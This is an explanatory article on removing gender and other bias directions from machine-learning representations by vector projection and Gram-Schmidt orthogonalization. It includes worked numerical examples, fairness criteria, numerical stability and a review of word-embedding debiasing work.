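# Removing a Bias Direction from Learned Representations by Gram-Schmidt Orthogonalization

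## Representations, protected attributes and the idea of a bias direction

Projecting out a bias direction is a technique for making a machine-learning model depend less on a characteristic such as gender or race. Models convert each input, such as a word, an image or a job application, into a list of numbers called a vector. A characteristic like gender often corresponds to one measurable direction among these vectors. The technique estimates that direction and subtracts each vector's component along it. If there are several directions to remove, the Gram-Schmidt process first makes them perpendicular to one another. The best-known early version is in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), which applied the technique to gender stereotypes in word vectors.

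### Vectors, angles and linear classifiers

A representation, written x, is the list of numbers that encodes an input. Representations of words, and feature vectors that several tasks share, are usually called embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues used 300 numbers per word, and even a small language model today has thousands per layer, but the same geometry applies with two.

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so (3, 4) has length √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing a vector by its length gives a unit vector, here (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction and has length 1.

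The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so (3, 4) · (4, 3) = 12 + 12 = 24. Dividing the dot product by both vectors' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which here is 24/25 = 0.96. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, −1 means they point in opposite directions, and 0 means they are perpendicular. For example, (3, 4) and (4, −3) are perpendicular because their dot product is 12 − 12 = 0. For word embeddings, the cosine is the common measure of how similar two words are. The dot product of a vector with a unit vector gives the vector's component along that direction, meaning how far it extends that way.

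A linear classifier takes the dot product of x with a list of weights and compares the result with a threshold. With weights (4, −3) and a threshold of 5, the input (4, 3) scores 7 and gets a yes, while (3, 4) scores 0 and gets a no. The input (6, 8) is twice as long as (3, 4) but also scores 0, because both are perpendicular to the weights. Only the component of x along the weight vector affects the score. The technique uses this property by making the component along some direction zero for every input, so that no choice of weights can recover it.

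### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

A protected attribute, written Z, is a characteristic that a decision should not depend on. Its values define the protected classes. United States law recognizes race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth, among others, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note in the *Classification* chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning*.

Leaving a protected attribute out of the input fails as a remedy because other features encode the attribute redundantly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) made this argument in *Fairness Through Awareness* and called the approach "fairness through blindness". Their oldest example is redlining, the denial of financial services to neighborhoods whose residents are mostly poor or people of color, where an address stands in for race. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls a feature that correlates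 with a protected attribute in this way a proxy.

Some proxies are strong on their own. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) reports that four language models, shown only an honorific and a name, identified gender in 99.9% of answers. They identified race less consistently, recognizing Arab candidates from the name alone in 93.5% of answers and Black candidates in 45.8%.

Redacting names is easy enough, but weak proxies are a harder problem because they add up. The *Classification* chapter gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which correlated slightly with being female in the United States. On its own, this correlation is useless for guessing one person's gender, but a browsing history contains hundreds of such signals. Suppose that each feature follows a bell curve in two equally large groups, that the group averages are a fifth of a standard deviation apart, and that the features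 vary independently within each group. One feature then identifies the right group about 54% of the time. Adding up n features puts the group averages 0.2√n standard deviations apart, which gives 84% accuracy with 100 features and 98% with 400.

People may be unable to identify the proxy for a protected attribute, as a study of medical images shows. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists generally believe to be almost impossible. The models reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) When the researchers looked for the source of the signal, they found no feature that could be deleted to remove it. A logistic regression on age,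 sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65, and in most cases a ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole.

Deleting protected attributes from résumés is standard practice. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that hint at a gender and an ethnicity to nameless résumés. They measured how well a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, recovered gender by the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 when there are neither. The score was 0.474 with languages alone. Activities raised it to 0.774, volunteering to 0.861 and hobbies to 0.980. They deliberately drew these cues from stereotypes, so the scores show how well a model can infer gender from fairly strong hints.

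Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write German résumés from profiles that were identical except for a male or female name, then removed the names and neutralized gendered job titles. A simple classifier using weighted word counts still recovered the gender of the deleted name, with an AUROC of 0.900 for résumés by ChatGPT and 0.915 for those by Gemini. The most reliable clue was "Fachkraft", a German word for a specialist that the models used more often when the name was female. Because the word is gender-neutral, editing out gendered language would not remove it. Ethnicity was barely recoverable from the same texts (AUROC 0.50 to 0.54), so leakage needs to be measured case by case.

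A model must be able to infer a protected attribute to be biased by it, but this ability does not prove discrimination. The inference may not change the model's decisions. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) found that language models identified a candidate's ethnocultural background 75.7% of the time from résumé prose alone, yet any common effect on suitability scores was below 0.13 points out of 100. Most models shortlisted everyone, so the test had little room to show a difference. Tan and colleagues did find consistent disparities across 18 models, with résumés suggesting Chinese and Caucasian men near the top.

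### From "she" minus "he" to a bias direction

If an attribute is spread over hundreds of features, a remedy has to act on the whole representation. The idea for how to do this came from word embeddings. Training places words that occur in similar contexts near one another, and the differences between word vectors capture relationships. For example, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". In the embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied, which was built from Google News text, the same difference is also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

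In a toy example with invented numbers, "she" is (0.96, 0.28) and "he" is (0, 1). Their difference is (0.96, −0.72), which has length 1.2, so the unit vector along it is u = (0.8, −0.6). If "nurse" is (0.8, 0.6) and "table" is (0.6, 0.8), the component of "nurse" along u is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, which leans toward "she", and that of "table" is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. As a result, "nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.936 with "she" and 0.6 with "he", while "table" has 0.8 with both. The gender direction combines both coordinates, so deleting the first entry of every vector would still leave "she" and "he" different in the second, at 0.28 and 1.

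With real vectors, Bolukbasi and colleagues computed the component of occupation words along "she" minus "he". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" extreme, and maestro, skipper and protege were at the "he" extreme. They also asked crowd workers in the United States to rate how stereotyped each occupation was. The rank correlation between these ratings and the components was 0.51, so the direction only partly matches what people regard as stereotypes. The orderings from different embeddings agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.81 between the Google News vectors and a set learned from web pages with a different algorithm.

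The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is a noisy estimate of a gender direction, because "man" can also mean people in general or be a verb. "Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker? Debiasing Word Embeddings" therefore compared ten word pairs, including "her" and "his", and "daughter" and "son". The differences were not parallel, but one direction accounted for most of the variation among them. A bias direction, b, is an estimated vector of this kind, along which representations differ by protected attribute. Dividing b by its length gives the unit vector u. If an attribute needs several directions, the space they span is called a bias subspace.

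### Probes

Researchers test whether a representation reveals an attribute by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the attribute from the representation. A linear probe is a probe that uses a linear classifier. High accuracy means that the information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that low accuracy can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it.

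Test data can also make a probe look weak. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, report that probes on language models score an AUROC of about 1.0 on matched pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", but 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text, where most sentences carry no demographic marker. The missing markers explain much of the drop. If 30% of texts carry a marker, then neither text does in 49% (0.7 × 0.7) of the pairs used to compute AUROC, and the probe can only guess. Even if it ranked every other pair correctly, it would score 0.51 + 0.245 = 0.755. A score of 0.7 on such text is therefore compatible with a model that encodes gender almost perfectly.

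A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information the probe found. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a linear probe on a small Llama language model identified, with up to 71.7% accuracy, the gender of the name signed under a prompt, but changing the name did not affect the model's output. A probe also tests only for an attribute that someone thought to label, and *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes this limitation as inherent in the method.

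### Two criteria of fairness

Whether removing a direction helps depends on what counts as fair. Two criteria matter most here, and they can conflict.

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, or equal average scores, across groups. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes it as a stronger version of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups among people with the same true label. The true label, Y, is what the model has a legitimate reason to predict, such as whether a borrower will repay.

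Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, with 50 qualified in A and 30 in B. A perfect selector picks exactly those 50 and 30. It makes no errors, so it satisfies equalized odds, but its selection rates differ enough to fail the four-fifths rule (30/50 = 0.6). Selecting 40 from each group would achieve parity, but only by rejecting 10 qualified people in A and accepting 10 unqualified people in B. Qualified applicants would then be selected 80% of the time in A and 100% of the time in B, which violates equalized odds.

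Hardt and colleagues use this sort of case to argue against demographic parity, and add that a firm could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Equalized odds also has a weakness, because it relies on the labels Y being correct. If past injustice shaped the labels, equal error rates measured against them will preserve that injustice.

Projecting out a direction does not use the label Y. If the projection removed all information about the protected attribute Z, any score computed from the representation would satisfy demographic parity, whatever the task, but it might not satisfy equalized odds.

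### The argument in three premises

The case for the technique rests on three claims, each of which could be false while the others hold.

1. The attribute lies along a measurable direction. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, call the general form of this claim the linear bias subspace hypothesis: some linear subspace fully contains the bias information. "Fully" is a lot to ask. The word-pair evidence shows that a gender direction exists and means something, which is weaker than showing that nothing about gender lies outside it.

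2. Removing the component along that direction stops later models from using the attribute. The stated aim of Ravfogel and colleagues is to prevent any linear predictor from recovering it, and most later models are not linear. Suppose that one group sits at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in equal numbers and the other at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two averages coincide, so subtracting one from the other yields no bias direction at all, yet a model that multiplies the two numbers separates the groups perfectly.

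3. Nothing legitimate lies along it. For a linear classifier this means that the weights the task needs are perpendicular to u. In the toy example, a task with weights (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.28 with u = (0.8, −0.6), so removing u changes its scores. Bolukbasi and colleagues met the problem at once, since "queen" ought to stay female, and they exempted words that are gendered by definition. A hospital has no such word list. The right medication sometimes depends on race because race correlates with an underlying cause, and the *Classification* chapter warns that forcing the two to be uncorrelated can harm the patient.

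## How projection and the Gram-Schmidt process remove directions

Removing a direction from a representation takes a dot product and a subtraction. Repeating these steps removes several directions, provided they are perpendicular to one another. The geometry is the same for any direction, whether or not it captures a bias.

### The projection formula

Let x be a representation and u a unit vector along the bias direction. Subtracting c times u from x gives x − cu, and the right c makes this perpendicular to u. The dot product of x − cu with u is x·u − c(u·u). Because u has length 1, u·u equals 1, so the dot product is zero exactly when c = x·u, which is the component of x along u. The edited vector is therefore

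x' = x − (x·u)u

For x = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the component of x along u is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2u = (1.2, 1.6) from x leaves x' = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of x' with u is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so x' has no component along u.

If the bias direction b does not have length 1, the formula must divide by b·b: x' = x − ((x·b)/(b·b))b. For x = (2, 1) and b = (3, 4), this gives x' = (2, 1) − (10/25)(3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). Forgetting the division is an easy programming mistake, and here it would give (−28, −39).

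*Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini, 2018) applied this formula to word vectors of 300 numbers, with b as the difference between the vectors for "himself" and "herself". Many papers write the formula as x' = Px, where P = I − uuᵀ is a matrix, a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another. I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and uuᵀ is the matrix of all products of two entries of u. For u = (0.6, 0.8), the rows of P are (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). *IndicFairFace* (2026) uses a matrix of the same form to reduce geographical bias in models that embed images and text together.

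### What the projection keeps and loses

The vector x' is closer to x than any other vector perpendicular to u. Let y be any vector perpendicular to u. The difference x − y is the sum of (x·u)u, which runs along u, and x' − y, which is perpendicular to u. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from x to y is (x·u)² plus the squared distance from x' to y. Only the second term depends on y, and it is zero when y = x'. In the example, the distance from x to x' is 2. The zero vector is also perpendicular to u, but its distance from x is √5, or about 2.24.

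Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, describe the projection as the least harmful linear way to remove the information a classifier uses, because it moves the representations the least. Harm in this sense does not include damage to task performance.

Removing the component along u reduces the squared distance between two vectors by the square of the difference between their components along u, so no pair moves further apart. Two words with equal components toward "she" stay the same distance apart, while a word with a large component toward "she" and one with a large component toward "he" move closer together.

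Repeating the projection changes nothing, because x' has no component along u left to subtract. In matrix terms, P times P equals P. If a model still shows bias after the projection, the remaining bias must come from other directions, from nonlinear patterns or from somewhere else in the system.

The projection also destroys information permanently. The vectors (2, 1) and (1.4, 0.2) differ by exactly u, and both become (0.8, −0.6), so no later step can recover the original vector from the result. The edited vector has as many entries as before, but they now satisfy 0.6x₁' + 0.8x₂' = 0, so one entry can be computed from the rest. As Sutton and colleagues note, the projection effectively reduces n dimensions to n − 1.

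Removing one dimension often matters little in a 300-dimensional embedding but is drastic in a two-dimensional one. In the earlier toy embedding with u = (0.8, −0.6), "she" and "he" both become (0.48, 0.64), "nurse" becomes (0.576, 0.768), and "table" stays at (0.6, 0.8). All four now lie on a single line.

### Fixed and retrained classifiers

For a linear classifier with fixed weights w, projecting the features has the same effect as projecting the weights. Substituting the formula into the score gives

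w·x' = w·x − (x·u)(w·u) = (w − (w·u)u)·x

The expression on the right applies edited weights to the original x, using the same projection formula to edit the weights. With w = (1, 2), the score of the original x = (2, 1) is 4, and the score of x' = (0.8, −0.6) is −0.4. Editing the weights instead gives the same score. Since w·u = 2.2, the edited weights are (1, 2) − 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.32, 0.24), and their dot product with the original x is −0.64 + 0.24 = −0.4.

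A developer can therefore edit one list of weights instead of changing millions of stored representations. For a network layer with many outputs, the developer makes the same edit to each output's weights. The equivalence fails if a nonlinear step, such as rescaling each vector to length 1, comes between the projection and the weights.

It also fails once someone retrains the classifier. Let u = (1, 0), so that projection sets the first feature to zero, and let the original score be 2x₁ + x₂. With fixed weights, the score after projection is just x₂. Now suppose both features average zero and are correlated, with x₁ averaging 0.5t among inputs where x₂ = t. The best estimate of the missing 2x₁ is then x₂, so a classifier retrained by least squares to reproduce the old scores will give x₂ a weight of 2 instead of 1.

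If the first feature represented gender, the second is now a proxy for it, and any gap between men and women in the second feature has twice the effect. Retraining usually recovers accuracy, but it can recover bias in the same way. It cannot recover the bias linearly if the remaining features contain no linear trace of the attribute. This is a much stronger condition than having no component along one chosen direction u.

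Removing only part of the component along u gives even less protection. Halving it halves its effect on a fixed classifier, but a retrained classifier can double the corresponding weight and produce the same scores as before. The component is useless to a retrained classifier only if it is the same for every input.

Researchers often retrain the classifier after projection, because it may perform badly if its weights relied on the removed component. Ravfogel and colleagues train a whole network, project the representations that enter its last layer, and then retrain only that layer.

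Plain gradient training on projected inputs never changes the component of a linear classifier's weights along u, because each update adds multiples of the inputs, which have no component along u. Retraining from the old weights therefore keeps their component along u, while retraining from zero leaves it at zero. A leftover component has no effect as long as every input is projected, but it affects the output again if a deployed system skips the projection. Projecting the final weights as well removes this risk.

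### Setting the component to an average instead of zero

Zero in a representation is often just the origin of whatever coordinates training produced, and two groups need not lie symmetrically around it. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the words "male" and "female" both fall on the female side of their gender direction, with "female" further out, so a component of zero is not midway between them.

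An affine edit sets the component to a reference value. It takes a reference vector m, such as the average representation, and removes only the difference between x's component and m's:

x' = x − ((x − m)·u)u

The component of x' along u is x·u − (x·u − m·u) = m·u, which is the same for every input. The edit x' = Px + (m·u)u is called affine because it adds a constant to a linear map. *Representation Surgery* (2024) studies affine functions more generally for editing what language models encode, either to hide a concept or to steer a representation from one value of the concept to another.

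Let m = (1.5, 2), with u = (0.6, 0.8) as before, so m·u = 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5. The component of x = (2, 1) along u is 2, so the edit adds 0.5u to raise it to 2.5, which gives (2.3, 1.4). This moves x by 0.5, while zeroing the component would move it by 2. Averaged over a dataset, the squared change is smallest when the reference value is the mean of the inputs' components along u. For three inputs with components of 2, 2.5 and 3, the average squared change is 0.17 with a reference value of 2.5 and 6.42 with a reference value of 0.

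The two edits differ by the constant vector (m·u)u, so they coincide if m·u = 0, for example when the developer has already subtracted the average from the data. Otherwise, whether the difference matters depends on what comes next:

- A retrained linear classifier with an adjustable threshold performs equally well either way, because the threshold can absorb the constant. Distances between edited vectors are also the same.
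- A fixed linear classifier shifts all its scores by (m·u)(w·u). With w = (1, 2), this is 2.5 × 2.2 = 5.5, so x scores −0.4 after zeroing and 5.1 after the affine edit. Its original score was 4. With a threshold of 3, zeroing turns a yes into a no and the affine edit does not.
- A nonlinear model can respond unpredictably to zeroing if zero lies far from the values it met in training, which is a particular concern for the later layers of a language model.

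The choice of m matters when groups differ in size. Suppose 90% of people belong to a group with a component of 1 and 10% to a group with a component of 3. Setting m to the overall average gives 1.2, so a fixed classifier would treat everyone almost like a member of the majority. Setting it to the midpoint between the two group averages gives 2. Both choices hide the group equally well from a linear classifier, but they can lead to different decisions.

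### Rescaling to unit length

Word vectors usually have length 1. If such a vector has component c along u, projection shortens it to length √(1 − c²). Bolukbasi et al. and Sutton et al. both rescale the result to length 1, which multiplies every remaining component by 1/√(1 − c²).

Let the gender direction be u = (1, 0, 0). Projection turns (0.8, 0.48, 0.36) into (0, 0.48, 0.36), which has length 0.6. Rescaling to unit length gives (0, 0.8, 0.6), which enlarges the remaining entries by two-thirds. For a unit vector with a component of 0.28 along u, they would grow by only 4%. The words that lean most toward one gender therefore lose the largest component along u, and their other components grow the most. If those other components still contain traces of gender, rescaling enlarges the traces too.

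Cosine similarity has the same effect even without rescaling the vectors, because it divides by their lengths. For example, (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0) have opposite components along u. Their cosine is −0.28 before projection and 1 afterwards. The vectors (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6) have the same component along u but are otherwise orthogonal, so their cosine falls from 0.64 to 0.

Bolukbasi and colleagues use this change to measure how much gender contributes to the similarity of two words. Their measure is the share of the original similarity that disappears after projection and rescaling. It was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball" and 20% for "bookkeeper" and "softball". For "pitcher" and "softball" it was −1%, so the two became slightly more similar.

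If a vector's component along u has been set to zero, rescaling the vector leaves that component at zero. If an affine edit instead gives vectors the same nonzero component along u, rescaling them to unit length can make their components differ again, so the two steps do not combine well. For example, suppose two vectors both have a component of 3 along u after the edit, and their perpendicular parts have lengths 4 and 2.25. Their full lengths are 5 and 3.75, so rescaling changes their components along u to 0.6 and 0.8.

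### Why two directions interfere

A developer may want to remove several directions, such as two estimates of gender or one direction each for gender and race. Applying the projection formula to each in turn fails when the directions are not perpendicular.

The directions b₁ = (1, 0, 0) and b₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Removing b₁ from x = (1, 1, 1) gives (0, 1, 1). This vector's component along b₂ is 0.8, and subtracting 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.48, 0.64, 0) gives (−0.48, 0.36, 1). The result is perpendicular to b₂, but it again has a b₁ component, −0.48.

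Reversing the order only moves the problem to b₂. Subtracting both original components at once is worse, because it subtracts the overlap between the directions twice.

| Procedure | Result | Component along b₁ | Component along b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove b₁, then b₂ | (−0.48, 0.36, 1) | −0.48 | 0 |
| Remove b₂, then b₁ | (0, −0.12, 1) | 0 | −0.096 |
| Subtract both original components | (−0.84, −0.12, 1) | −0.84 | −0.6 |
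| Gram-Schmidt, then remove both | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The second subtraction creates a new b₁ component because b₂ points partly along b₁. For example, the vector (0, 1, 1) has no b₁ component, but the same two steps take it to (−0.48, 0.36, 1). The size of the new component is the vector's b₂ component just before that subtraction times the cosine between the two directions, here 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

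Removing the second direction brings back none of the first if the two are perpendicular, because the cosine is zero, or if they are parallel, because the first step leaves nothing for the second to subtract. The returning component is largest at 45 degrees, where it would be 0.5 in this example.

Repeating the two steps eventually works, because each round multiplies the unwanted component by the squared cosine, so −0.48 becomes −0.173 and then −0.062. With a cosine of 0.99, however, shrinking the component a hundredfold takes about 230 rounds.

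### The Gram-Schmidt process

The Gram-Schmidt process solves the problem by first replacing the directions with perpendicular ones. It keeps b₁ and projects it out of b₂. The component of b₂ along b₁ is 0.6, so subtracting it leaves (0, 0.8, 0), and dividing by the length gives (0, 1, 0). Removing (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) from x = (1, 1, 1) leaves (0, 0, 1), which has no component along either of the original directions. This works because b₂ is 0.6 times the first new vector plus 0.8 times the second, so any vector perpendicular to both new vectors is also perpendicular to b₂.

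For directions b₁ to bₖ, the process is as follows:

1. Divide b₁ by its length to get q₁.
2. For each later direction bⱼ, subtract its components along all the q vectors found so far: v = bⱼ − (bⱼ·q₁)q₁ − … − (bⱼ·qⱼ₋₁)qⱼ₋₁.
3. If v is zero, discard bⱼ, because the earlier directions already cover it. Otherwise divide v by its length to get the next q vector.
4. Edit each representation by subtracting its components along all the q vectors: x' = x − (x·q₁)q₁ − (x·q₂)q₂ − …

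*Gram‐Schmidt orthogonalization* (Leon, Björck and Gander, 2012) traces the name to a 1907 paper by Erhard Schmidt, who considered his procedure essentially the same as one J. P. Gram published in 1883. Pierre-Simon Laplace had used a related version in 1820. He wanted to estimate the masses of Jupiter and Saturn from astronomical observations, according to *Gram–Schmidt Orthogonalization* (Björck, 2010).

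The order of the directions affects the q vectors but not the edited representations. Starting from b₂ gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0), and removing these from (1, 1, 1) again leaves (0, 0, 1). If b₁ is a gender direction, b₂ is a race direction, and the process starts from b₁, then q₂ is only the part of the race direction that does not overlap with gender, so removing q₂ alone would not remove b₂.

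In matrix form, the q vectors are the columns of a matrix Q, and the projection is P = I − QQᵀ. As with a single direction, the result is the nearest vector perpendicular to all the removed directions, projecting again changes nothing, and a fixed linear classifier gives the same scores if the developer applies P to its weights instead of to the representation. Removing k independent directions leaves the vectors in a space with k fewer dimensions.

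Step 2 also produces a QR decomposition, B = QR, where B is the matrix of original directions and each column of R contains the coefficients for rebuilding one of them from the q vectors. In the example, the rows of R are (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8), so the second column gives b₂ = 0.6q₁ + 0.8q₂. Numerical software packages include a QR function, so most users never program the process themselves. Some of these functions return q vectors with the opposite sign, which doesn't affect QQᵀ.

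The projection can also be computed without the Gram-Schmidt process. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) derives a formula for it by finding the vector nearest to x that is perpendicular to every direction. This vector equals x minus a combination of the directions, and the perpendicularity requirement determines how much of each to subtract. The result is P = I − B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ, provided that no direction is a combination of the others. For x = (1, 1, 1), the separate components, 1 and 1.4, were both too large. The correct amounts are 0.25 of b₁ and 1.25 of b₂, which add up to (1, 1, 0).

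Some methods produce perpendicular directions from the start and do not need Gram-Schmidt. Bolukbasi and colleagues define a bias subspace by the main axes of variation among their word pairs, which are always perpendicular. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method in *Null It Out*, trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, projects out its weight vector, and then trains another classifier on the projected data. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that these weight vectors are perpendicular if each classifier has a convex loss and gradient training starts from zero. Training then only adds multiples of the projected inputs to the weights, and these inputs have no component along the earlier directions. Under these conditions, multiplying the successive projection matrices, as *IndicFairFace* does, gives the correct joint projection. For directions chosen separately, the product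 is generally not a projection.

"Orthogonalization" can also refer to residualization, a different operation that uses similar algebra. *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (2023) applies a QR decomposition to a table of patients' protected attributes, not to directions in the embedding of their chest X-rays. It then removes from each feature, across all patients, whatever a linear combination of those attributes can explain. Suppose a feature is 3 and 5 for two women and 1 and 3 for two men, and the table has one column marking women and another marking men. The operation subtracts each group's average, leaving −1, 1, −1 and 1. Unlike projection along a fixed direction, residualization requires the protected attributes of every new patient.

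### Rounding and nearly parallel directions

Computers round the numbers they store, and the Gram-Schmidt process can magnify the rounding errors. When b₂ is nearly parallel to b₁, subtracting the part of b₂ that lies along b₁ leaves a very short vector, and rounding errors make up a larger share of it. Dividing this vector by its length then enlarges the errors along with the rest of the vector.

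For two unit vectors with m entries, Björck estimates that the dot product of the computed q vectors, which should be zero, can be as large as about (m + 2)ε/sin θ, where θ is the angle between the original vectors and ε is the relative rounding error. In standard double precision, where ε is about 10⁻¹⁶, the estimate for 300 entries and an angle of one degree is about 2 × 10⁻¹², which is negligible. In single precision, where ε is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, it is about 0.001.

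Classical Gram-Schmidt computes all the components of bⱼ from the original bⱼ and then subtracts them. The modified version subtracts each component as soon as it is known and computes the next one from what remains. The two versions give the same result for two vectors, and without rounding they would agree for any number. With three or more vectors, the modified version handles rounding better because each later subtraction partly corrects the errors of earlier ones.

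Björck compared them on ten vectors of 50 entries he constructed to be nearly dependent. The condition number in the table measures how close the vectors are to being dependent. It is 1 for perpendicular unit vectors and 2 for b₁ and b₂ above. *Block Gram-Schmidt algorithms and their stability properties* (Carson, Lund and colleagues, 2020) defines the loss of orthogonality as the size of I − QᵀQ, which is zero when the q vectors are exactly perpendicular and have length 1.

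| Vectors processed | Condition number | Loss, classical version | Loss, modified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 5 | 490,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 8 | 12 million | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10 | 1 billion | 0.54 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

By the tenth vector, the classical version's output was no longer even roughly perpendicular. In the modified version, this loss of perpendicularity grows in proportion to the condition number. Carson and colleagues note that in the classical version it can grow faster than the square of the condition number. Running either version twice reduces the loss to the level of ordinary rounding error, unless the vectors are so close to redundant that the computer's precision is too low to distinguish them.

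These cases are extreme for bias removal. Two directions with a cosine of 0.99 have a condition number of only 14, and a developer can compute Q once in double precision even if the model uses lower precision. The risk is greater for methods that remove dozens of directions one after another. Ravfogel and colleagues found that repeatedly multiplying projection matrices accumulates errors. They instead add up the matrices uuᵀ for all the directions and find the vectors that the sum maps to zero, which are exactly the vectors perpendicular to every direction.

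Sampling noise can cause the same problem, and more precise arithmetic does not fix it. Suppose that two estimates of one gender direction are (1, 0, 0) and (0.9998, 0.02, 0). The small second entry may be only noise from a limited sample of words. The Gram-Schmidt process still rescales it to the unit vector (0, 1, 0), and the projection then removes that whole dimension, which may be unrelated to gender. Discarding directions whose remainder is very short avoids this, but requires choosing a cutoff for the length.

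### Ben Schmidt's "genderless" word vectors

Ben Schmidt's blog post *Rejecting the gender binary*, published on October 29, 2015, was an early use of projection on gender in word embeddings, but it left out the step that makes directions perpendicular. It appeared nine months before the paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who describe his work as independent of theirs. He is not the Schmidt of the Gram-Schmidt process.

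Schmidt trained word vectors of 500 numbers on about 14 million reviews from RateMyProfessors. He wanted to see how words would relate to each other without gender, mainly to study how students write about male and female teachers. "Rejection" is another name for the projection formula, which explains the title.

The published code removes the direction "he" minus "she" from every word vector and then removes "man" minus "woman", with both differences computed from the original embedding. In a later version of Schmidt's software package, the rejection function in *R/matrixFunctions.R* subtracts each vector's projection onto the given direction but does not make successive directions perpendicular. On this reading of the code, the second subtraction can restore part of what the first removed, as with b₁ and b₂ above. The final vectors are therefore perpendicular to "man" minus "woman", but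 not necessarily to "he" minus "she".

The post's results fit this reading. Schmidt ranked pairs of masculine and feminine words by how much of the difference between them the gender directions explained. Completely removing both directions would have made "man" identical to "woman" and "he" identical to "she", so the two pairs should have tied for first place. "He" and "she" did come first, but "man" and "woman" came fifth, behind "himself" and "herself" and "his" and "her". The sequential method would produce such a gap. The first rejection makes "he" and "she" identical, and they stay identical after the second. "Man" and "woman" end up some distance apart unless the two gender directions are parallel or perpendicular. If the cosine between the directions were 0.6, 48% of the original distance would remain.

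A small change to the code would fix this. After the first rejection, the code would compute the difference between "man" and "woman" from the edited vectors instead of the original ones. Subtracting two projected vectors gives the same result as projecting their difference, so the new difference is exactly the second direction that the Gram-Schmidt process would produce.

The two rejections had a large effect despite the flaw. In the original embedding, the 20 words nearest to "she" included "lady", "bubbly" and "ditzy". Afterward, the nearest word was "he", and "guy" had risen from 1,826th place to about sixth.

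## Debiasing word embeddings, and the finding that bias remains

Schmidt removed gender from every word, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues exempted words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen". Much of the later work on word embeddings built on or criticized their 2016 method, hard debiasing.

### Hard and soft debiasing

The first step estimates the gender direction from ten word pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. For each pair, the method subtracts the average of the two word vectors from each vector. This leaves two opposite vectors, each half as long as the difference between the original two. The gender direction g is the top principal component of the resulting 20 vectors, the direction along which they vary most.

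To check the pairs, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition and words that fit a gender stereotype. They then classified each word by whether it was closer to "she" or to "he", which gave the expected gender for 92% of the words gendered by definition and 89% of the stereotyped words. Using "Mary" and "John" instead gave the expected gender for only 75% of the words gendered by definition.

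How well a single direction summarizes the pairs depends on the embedding. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) report in *It's All in the Name* that the top component explained 60% of the variation among the pairs in the original study, but little more than 40% in embeddings they trained on news text and Wikipedia.

The second step, neutralizing, projects g out of every vector for a word on a list of gender-neutral words and rescales the result to length 1. "Grandmother" is not on that list, so it keeps its gender component. The word is female by definition, and "she" should still relate to "grandmother" as "he" does to "grandfather".

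The vector for "grandmother" can also carry stereotypes that lie outside the gender direction g. In the Google News embedding, "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and the gap is wider than for other gender pairs. A third step, equalizing, addresses this by giving both words of a pair the same vector outside g and equal and opposite components along g.

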